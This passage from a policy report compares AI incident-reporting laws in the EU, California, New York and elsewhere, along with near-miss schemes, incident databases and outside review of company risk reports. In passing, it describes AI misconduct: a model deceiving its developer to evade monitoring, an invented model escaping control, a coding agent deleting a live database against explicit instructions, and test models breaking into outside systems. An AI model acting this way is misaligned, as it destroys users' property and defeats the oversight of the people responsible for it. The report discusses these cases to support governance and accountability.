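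AI Office officials can enter the premises of companies the Office supervises, copy records, question staff and order access to an AI system. They can fine a company for giving misleading answers and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it cooperates. The Office must also publish its decisions against companies, including their names. The Omnibus makes a breach of any applicable provision of the Act punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which would include a failure to report. Article 73 is not on the Act's general list of provisions that carry those fines, so each member state sets the penalty for providers the Office does not supervise.

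### The European duty for the most capable models

The other European duty has been in force since 2 August 2025. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Such models can do many different tasks and are powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

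Article 55 requires the provider to report to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate, but sets no deadline in days. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no point at which a company breaches a duty with no stated period. That goes a little too far, since a court can decide that a particular delay was undue. But a company can argue for a long time about what counts as undue, and a fixed deadline leaves much less room for that.

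The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supplies the numbers for companies that sign it. Its chapter on safety and security sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
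- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company then has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day category covers more than the four harms in the Act. A stolen model may not have hurt anyone yet, but the thief can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back.

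A signatory has to report an incident's timeline, harm and root cause, identify the model involved, and say what it has done in response. It should also mention related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. Anthropic has signed the code and so accepted these terms for serious incidents in Europe.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, separate from the one for high-risk systems. The law firm act legal's guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reassurance is useful because a company's lawyers may otherwise advise it to write as little as possible, but it does not protect the company from a lawsuit over the incident itself.

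Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign still has the duty under Article 55 but can choose another way to show that it complies. The AI Office enforces the duty whether or not a company has signed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also test models itself, and its rules on evaluations let it request access through an API or by further technical means, including source code. If a company blames an incident on a user's unusual instructions in its report, the Commission has the legal power to test the model with those instructions.

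### California's critical safety incidents

California took a narrower approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. On its page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, Cal OES concedes that the major developers had already voluntarily published safety frameworks, but it justifies a legal duty by saying that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

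The duty to report falls on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The reportable events are "critical safety incidents". The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
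- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law uses "catastrophic risk" for very large dangers, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists several exclusions, including information that the public can easily find elsewhere and a fall in the value of shares.

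The first three parts apply only after somebody has been harmed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* identifies the deception clause as the only one in the California and EU laws that clearly applies without confirmed harm. If a model secretly switched off its own monitoring while working on a company's code, the developer might have to report it even if nothing had broken. But the developer would first have to conclude that the behaviour materially increased a catastrophic risk, and it would make that judgement alone, using evidence that only it holds.

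A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours so that someone can respond.

The report can be short. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires Cal OES to set up a form with the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The company may add to the report later. Unlike the European code, the law does not require the company to explain the cause.

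The law gives internal use special attention because a company may run a powerful model on its own work long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies the agency in writing of another reasonable schedule. Because they are required even when no incident has occurred, they can give officials some warning before anything goes wrong.

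Members of the public can also use the Cal OES portal, but the agency is required to review only developers' reports. A user who reports a dangerous model therefore has no guarantee that anyone will read the report.

The public cannot read what the developers file either, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general or Cal OES may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state bodies. From January 2027 Cal OES must also produce an annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

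Only the attorney general can sue over a failure to report. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the amount depends on the severity of the offence. Only large frontier developers face this penalty, so a smaller developer that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report but could not be fined for failing to. Few companies can afford that much computing on less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the exemption covers few developers for now, but it could cover more as training gets cheaper.

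SB 53 also lets employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents sue if their company retaliates against them for raising concerns about catastrophic risk or breaches of the law. During the 15 days a company has to decide whether an event qualifies, these employees are often the only other people who know about it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version tied the duty to disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version uses California's definition instead, so companies can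 apply one test in both states.

The two states still set different reporting deadlines. New York's 72 hours leave a company little time to find out what happened, so its first report may be mostly guesswork. California's 15 days allow a better account, but an official who wants to warn other developers would get it much later. New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Fines there can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

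Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and covers critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. It also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI. Congress has not enacted a reporting duty, but SB 53 leaves room for one. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent, and a developer may then follow that instead, even if it does not require reporting to California.

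### The four duties compared

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | Any frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms; the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | As in California |
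| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories of the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Cal OES; another suitable authority for urgent notices | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
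| What is public | No general duty to publish reports | No general duty to publish reports | Individual reports exempt from records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports by the new office |
| Maximum penalty | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
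| Starts | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Two invented cases from March 2027 show how these differences would affect a company. In the first, a frontier model escapes its developer's control and damages the controls of a European power grid beyond repair, and a patient on a home ventilator dies. A developer that has signed the EU code must report to the AI Office within two days because of the damage to the grid. New York allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, unless more people are in imminent danger, in which case the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The company would have to send different forms to several offices while its engineers were still trying to stop the model.

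In the second case, thieves copy the weights of the same model and nobody is hurt. The European code requires a report within five days. California and New York do not require one, because their clause on stolen weights applies only if death or bodily injury results. Officials in California, where many of these models are made, could hear about the theft later than officials in Brussels, or learn of it from the news.

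The timetable also means that in December 2026 the duties in the table clearly bind only developers of the most capable models. Most companies that sell AI for hiring, lending or policing have no AI-specific duty in either place to report the harm it causes, although privacy, product safety or other laws may require them to report it.

### How rare such duties are elsewhere

Laws of this kind are rare outside the EU and a few American states. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Their records on serious incident reporting include 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 78 cases where the researchers looked for a provision and confirmed there was none.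 These figures count records, and one jurisdiction can have several.

Schwab and colleagues say a working duty to report needs four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a time limit, and a consequence for not reporting. By this standard, most of the 27 provisions are incomplete. Nineteen state no consequence, and only three state both a time limit and a consequence. Two of those three are the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that requires courts to report problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours.

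Outside the EU, the study found no binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. Eight jurisdictions had no reporting provision, among them Canada, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own but rely on EU law. The study is a working paper and counts only provisions that deliberately address AI. In many of these countries, ordinary privacy law may still require an AI failure that leaks personal data to be reported.

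South Korea has a detailed general AI law, with binding obligations and a threshold based on computing power, but neither the law nor its enforcement decree sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The closest equivalent is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which ask financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately about an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk. When Schwab and colleagues wrote, the government was consulting on a further notice for operators of the most powerful systems, and this may fill part of the gap.

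Japan's two provisions concern government procurement. A ministry that buys an AI system has to report incidents to another part of the government, and its supplier has duties too, but a company that sells the same system to a private hospital has no such duties. Japan has put more effort into the voluntary Hiroshima framework.

India has tended to attach AI to existing duties. Its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, requires notice of certain incidents within six hours and has added AI-assisted exploitation to the list. This is quick to set up because the reporting channel and staff already exist. But Schwab and colleagues point out that an existing channel also keeps its original criteria for what must be reported. If an AI system gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice without leaking data or interrupting a service, none of these duties might require a report.

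China also mandates reporting, but of different events. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI concerns illegal content. Its rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, give operators as little as one hour to report the most urgent cases. An AI system's failure could fall under the cybersecurity rules if it caused a serious enough network incident. Neither set of rules has a category like California's for a model that deceives its developer.

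The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a broader survey, gives a similar impression. It assessed 24 countries on publicly available information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its measure is looser than Schwab and colleagues' because it can include arrangements that are not legal duties.

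### Narrow and confidential by design

Supporters and critics of the American laws agree about many of the facts above, but disagree about whether the narrow definitions and the secrecy are a sensible way to begin or defects that leave the duty with little effect.

Bommasani and colleagues give a practical reason for starting narrow, which is that schemes in other fields have sometimes collected so many minor reports that officials could not find the important ones. Handling mandatory cyber incident reports at the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, is also estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits probably far exceed that sum, but a state emergency office does not have a budget of that size. It could realistically review reports on a short list of severe events.

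The California report recommended starting with a narrow definition and regularly reviewing the reports for anything the criteria had missed. It also suggested that lawmakers could let the agency widen the criteria. SB 53's section on incident reporting follows the first recommendation more closely than the second. That section lets Cal OES make rules about equivalent federal standards but does not let it add new kinds of incident. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model", which determine which companies the law covers. If the first annual summary in 2027 shows that hardly any events met the definition of an incident, the legislature would probably have to change that definition.

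There is a similar case for keeping reports confidential. A frank account of how a model escaped its controls might help someone repeat the escape, and a company will write more openly if its competitors and its users' lawyers can't read the report. But confidentiality makes the public figures hard to interpret. If Cal OES reports two incidents in a year, a reader will not know whether developers had only two or left others unreported. There are also so few frontier developers that an honest description of one incident might identify the company, which gives officials a reason to keep the summary vague.

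Confidential reports therefore need someone with the power to check them, and the objection that SB 53 lacks such a check is hard to dismiss. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". Singer and colleagues, who are much more favourable to SB 53, also want California to strengthen its means of evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

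The European rules are closer to "trust but verify" on this point than the California law that the phrase inspired. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model when it doubts a company's account. California's reporting rules let Cal OES read reports and send them to other officials, but give it no power to inspect the developer.

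## The case for collecting near misses and outside reports

Under European and American laws, companies mostly have to report harm that has already happened, so even an agency with full powers of inspection would mostly hear about harm after the fact. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the editors of the AI Incident Database think that is too late. They also want reports of small failures, from people both inside and outside the companies.

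*AI Incidents*, a CSET paper (Dixon and Frase, 2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when nobody else is at the junction. The same fault could cause a crash on a busier day, so an investigator can look for its cause before anyone gets hurt. Near misses also show what prevented the harm. A hospital that recorded the wrong doses its nurses caught would know how much it depended on their checks before deciding to drop them.

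*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, favours reporting all incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues' summary, this is because some harms look insignificant individually but are severe in total. Wrongly rejecting one job application may seem minor, for example, but a hiring tool may make the same mistake with thousands of applicants. Heather Frase is an author of both this paper and Sidhu and colleagues' paper, so the two groups are not independent.

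Outside reports matter because companies see only part of what their systems do. The maker of a voice-cloning tool may see only a short, harmless-looking audio clip, while the person who receives a scam call made with it loses money. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents within a company's own services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

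Aviation shows how much extra reporters can add. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%.

Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in the 20 jurisdictions they studied covers only what one organisation controls, and that none requires anyone to combine reports from different providers. If three companies' models had the same weakness, officials could receive three reports without noticing the connection.

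### How aviation collects close calls

People who want AI companies to report near misses usually point to American aviation. A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), even if no other aircraft was near and nobody else noticed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and can suspend their licences, but it has NASA, which has no power over them, run ASRS. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before the report enters the database, and they send the pilot a dated receipt.

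If the FAA later learns about the wrong altitude and opens a case, the pilot can show the receipt. The FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the licence, as long as the mistake was not deliberate. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA's analysts also compare the report with others. If several pilots have misheard the same instruction at the same airport, NASA can alert the people able to change it and publish the lesson for other crews.

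ASRS had received more than two million reports by 2023, or about 40,000 a year on average. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting and say it has produced information that no other source had. They attribute its success to the removal of names from reports, the limits on enforcement, the choice of NASA to run it, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early.

The evidence on aviation isn't all favourable. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a study that combines accident records from several countries, cites research on American airlines in which past accidents helped predict later voluntary reporting. People may report more because an accident has frightened them, which would make the reports less of an early warning than supporters suggest. The study also cites interviews with pilots in Greece, who held back reports because they feared blame, stigma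 and damage to their careers.

American railways tried to copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with little success. Their Confidential Close Call Reporting System also sends reports to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to get most companies to take part.

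AI lacks several of the conditions that helped ASRS:

- **Industry support.** Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which investigators may need.
- **A single industry.** Aviation reports come from people who work with aircraft. AI causes harm in hospitals, banks and schools, where the people who see it may have nothing in common.
- **Unions.** The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with unions, which hardly exist in AI companies.
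- **A penalty to waive.** A pilot values the FAA's promise because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit.

Wei and Heim add that the close relationship between the FAA and airlines might look like regulatory capture if a government tried it with AI companies.

AI also has no equivalent of NASA's role in collecting aviation safety reports. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a national hub for AI incident reports, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. People filing reports could ask for confidentiality, and only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. Bills introduced in Congress in 2024 also proposed or explored a voluntary system at NIST,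 but Wei and Heim reported in July 2025 that the United States had not enacted such a system.

### What the public databases hold

Without an official channel for near misses, researchers rely on public collections, most of which depend on the news.

| Collection | How it finds events | How it classifies them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public submit news reports, and editors review them and group them into incidents | Several optional schemes, including one for harms and one for technical causes |
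| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software searches news outlets, and language models sort the stories | Type and severity of harm, people affected, industry and country |
| AIAAIC repository | Editors look for cases and review media reports that the public submits | Type of harm, sector, system and governance issues |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Takes its cases from the AI Incident Database | Causes, areas of risk, and severity of harm from 1 to 5 |
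| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers search 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press | What the AI agent did, what triggered it, which safeguards existed and whether harm followed |

The first three collections supplied the 9,001 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' count. The AI Incident Database grew from 547 incidents in September 2023 to more than 1,200 by October 2025. AIAAIC had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. The MIT tracker relabels existing cases, so its total depends on the AI Incident Database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest collection, which had 487 records by September 2026 and covers only AI that acts in some way, for example by using software tools.

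The editors' choices affect what each collection contains. AIAAIC's editors weigh a story's relevance, impact, credibility and amount of coverage, and they exclude speculation about superintelligence. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a researcher can't use them to count all its cases of financial loss, for example.

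*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, uses more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI leads to harm, which were then checked against a random sample of 200. Some harm is intentional, as when people misuse a system, attack it or design it to hurt others. The rest comes from errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, or the use of a working system in the wrong setting. Many cases involved simple systems built for one task, which would fall below computing thresholds like those in the California law.

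But the databases seldom contain enough information to explain a particular failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools the system used. This gap is serious because the main reason to study a near miss is to find its cause. A news story may show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions a business gave it, or a document it retrieved.

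### Why a count is not a rate

A growing database doesn't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous, because reported incidents can rise while the rate per user falls. Suppose one million people use a tool and newspapers report 20 incidents, and two years later ten million people use it and newspapers report 40. The count has doubled, but the number of reported incidents per million users has fallen from 20 to four. Comparing the safety of two systems therefore requires knowing how many people use each one and how often. Crash reports on automated cars have the same problem, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains, because a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash.

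News coverage distorts the count as well. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database contains too many attention-grabbing cases and probably too few dull ones, such as a system that works as designed but does not suit its setting. Journalists' interest also changes over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a study of fatal air accidents from 1996 to 2017 that found each accident received more news attention as accidents became rarer.

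The percentage of incident records that involve harm can mislead because it depends on how many warnings are counted. Of Kumar and colleagues' 487 records, 184 (38%) involved real harm. But 285 of the records were warnings from researchers who had reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved any harm. The other 202 records covered real attacks and unprovoked failures, and 179 of them involved harm. If researchers published twice as many warnings next year, the overall percentage would drop even if agents had become no safer.

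ASRS has the same limitation, and NASA says the reports can't show how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common. But they do show that a problem exists, and a hundred accounts of the same confusing instruction are reason enough to change it.

### A common form

Reports are more useful when they collect the same kinds of facts each time. To draw up the OECD's common reporting framework, Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, its portal on product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 more to cover gaps, for a total of 29.

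A real case shows what the form captures. In July 2025 an AI coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after a user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. A researcher who had read about the case could fill in the OECD form like this:

| OECD criterion | Possible answer |
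|---|---|
| Title (mandatory) | Coding agent deletes live database |
| Description (mandatory) | The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing |
| How the AI system relates to the incident (mandatory) | Direct cause |
| Submitter (mandatory) | Researcher with partial knowledge of the incident |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | Press reports; record AIR-2025-0061 in the Agent Incident Registry |
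| Severity (mandatory) | Incident |
| Harm type (mandatory) | Economic or property |
| Date | July 2025 |
| System and organisation | Replit's coding agent; Replit |
| Business function | ICT management and information security |
| Task | Content generation, or "other" |
| Autonomy level | High, since the agent acted against instructions |
| Link to the model or training data; steps to reproduce | Blank, because an outsider is unlikely to know |

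Several answers are debatable. Whoever lost the data might choose "serious incident" for severity, and the list of tasks has no obvious place for an agent that both writes and runs code. More importantly, none of the 29 criteria covers the agent's permissions. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know why the agent could delete a live database, but the submitter could only explain that in the box for additional information.

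The nine components that Dixon and Frase propose would capture more of this. They include the safeguards already in place (here, the code freeze and the user's instructions), what caused the harm, whether anyone could undo it, how the company responded and who was involved. Companies would have to attach technical documents about the system, the model and its training data.

An outsider could not supply those documents. Dixon and Frase designed their list mainly for companies under a legal duty and suggest a shorter version for the public, while the OECD wanted a form that anyone could complete. Dixon and Frase name seven factors for rating severity, including how long the harm lasted and how many people it reached, but don't combine them into a scale.

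### Three channels at once

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining a mandatory reporting channel for companies, a voluntary one for events that the mandate doesn't cover, and a third for the public, including journalists and watchdog groups. One national body would set minimum requirements, and agencies in fields such as health and transport would adapt them. The paper also proposes an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes but does not regulate airlines.

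Combining the channels makes sense because each has gaps. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Public reporting depends on what outsiders happen to see, and a mandate covers only what lawmakers thought to include.

Dixon and Frase would make reporting near misses mandatory, which is the most contentious part of their plan because near-miss schemes in other industries tend to be voluntary. A mandate is also hard to enforce when nobody has been harmed, since there is no victim to complain and often no outsider who knows about the event. Dixon and Frase would keep reporting voluntary for hazards that have not yet led to any event.

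European aviation offers some support for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, points to an EU regulation that does this while removing names and not punishing reporters, and it suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when airlines, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

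### Researchers who find flaws

Outside researchers often discover a weakness before it harms anyone, but they may not know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and databases. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and some developers had two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

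Having a separate reporting form for each company matters most when one trick works on several companies' models, because the researcher then has to fill in all the forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors, so if the researcher gives up after the first form, the other models may stay vulnerable.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which lets a researcher send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases, though not to regulators. Six fields are compulsory, and the rest depend on earlier answers. The researcher can also download the report without sending it. The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have yet to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

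Even with a better form, outside testers face legal risk. Someone who tries to make a chatbot produce forbidden material may be breaking its terms of use, and the company could close the account or sue. Longpre and colleagues therefore call for a safe harbour, a promise that people who test systems in good faith will not face such consequences. Bommasani and colleagues recommended the same for outside evaluators in California, but the state's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation and gives outside researchers no equivalent protection.

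A safe harbour would need limits. Possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime, even as evidence, and few reporting channels warn people about this. FLARE-AI has an early question about such images and directs anyone with a report involving them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material.

### Volume, false reports and blame

The most obvious objection to wide collection is that it would produce too many reports. Dixon and Frase exclude hazards and broader risks from their mandate for this reason. But their definition of a near miss includes harm that a person or system intercepted, and chatbot filters routinely block dangerous requests. Read literally, the definition could require a company to report every blocked request.

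A workable rule would need a threshold, such as reporting only failures that got past the main safeguard, but companies can exploit thresholds. Wei and Heim describe American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

Other industries filter reports in stages to reduce the volume. In the United States, local and state offices handle most pesticide reports and pass information up to national bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects countries to have their own reporting system before they join its international one. A hospital could likewise record its AI tools' minor errors and send a national body only the patterns that might also occur at other hospitals.

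Even filtered reports take work to review. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues started with 602 possible cases, merged 115 duplicates, and had a second person check the remaining 487. Those cases already had public sources, and an employee's tip about an unpublished failure would take much longer to check. ASRS shows that a permanent office can handle tens of thousands of reports a year, but in 2024 Dixon and Frase found that the main AI databases still depended on volunteers and private donations.

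Some reports will be wrong, and a few may be malicious. Kumar and colleagues admit a case only if they can find a source and quote the passage that supports it, and they set aside 52 leads that failed this test. This rule keeps out rumours, but also true accounts from people with no documents. Because ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous, NASA's staff can ask the reporter questions before they remove the name.

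The hardest objection to answer is that honest reporting can expose people to lawsuits or punishment. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies have similar worries, and some that expect lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records. Wei and Heim find wide agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt.

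That principle is harder to apply when the same fault later kills someone. Suppose a company reports a near miss in March and a patient dies from the same fault in June. The March report would be the best evidence that the company knew about the danger, so the patient's family would want to use it in court. If the law lets them, other companies will have a reason to stop reporting near misses. If it doesn't, the family may be unable to prove its case.

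## The case that reporting alone is not enough

A family that can use a company's report in court still depends on the company to have written it honestly. Some critics of reporting therefore want outsiders to check what companies write and officials to have the power to punish or stop a company when the facts are bad enough. Other critics think reporting rules already cost too much, give away secrets and shield the largest developers from competition.

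### Companies grading their own work

A developer that reports on itself chooses which tests to run, which results to mention and how to word the conclusion, and an alarming conclusion could cost it a lot of money. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

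Self-reports can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in three cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Staff had found the cases through an automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August, and found a fourth incident, from January, only because they were assembling records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

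Checking is only part of what these critics want. A developer that truthfully reports a dangerous model has complied with SB 53 and can still release it. Some people want governments to be able to block model releases, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued for this in June 2026. In September he also asked the whole industry to slow down. A voluntary slowdown needs outside checks even more than ordinary reporting does, because each company would have to believe that its rivals had slowed down too.

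### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how well a company's self-assessment stands up to checking comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In 2026 it reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports, which are practice reports that also argue how much danger remains. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

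| Date of review | What METR examined | Where it agreed | Where it objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | February report's section on AI automating research, plus some non-public material | Risk of catastrophe very low | Evidence in the report did not establish this |
| 20 October 2026 | August report's section on misalignment, in its internal version only | Risk low | Report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
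| 5 November 2026 | August report's section on AI automating research, in public and private versions, plus extensive internal data | Risk low | Public version understated how fast progress was accelerating |

Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reader who had only the report could not have known that the conclusion METR accepted was right.

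The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was smaller and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance weakens as abilities grow. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

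METR had far more access for its November work. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems.

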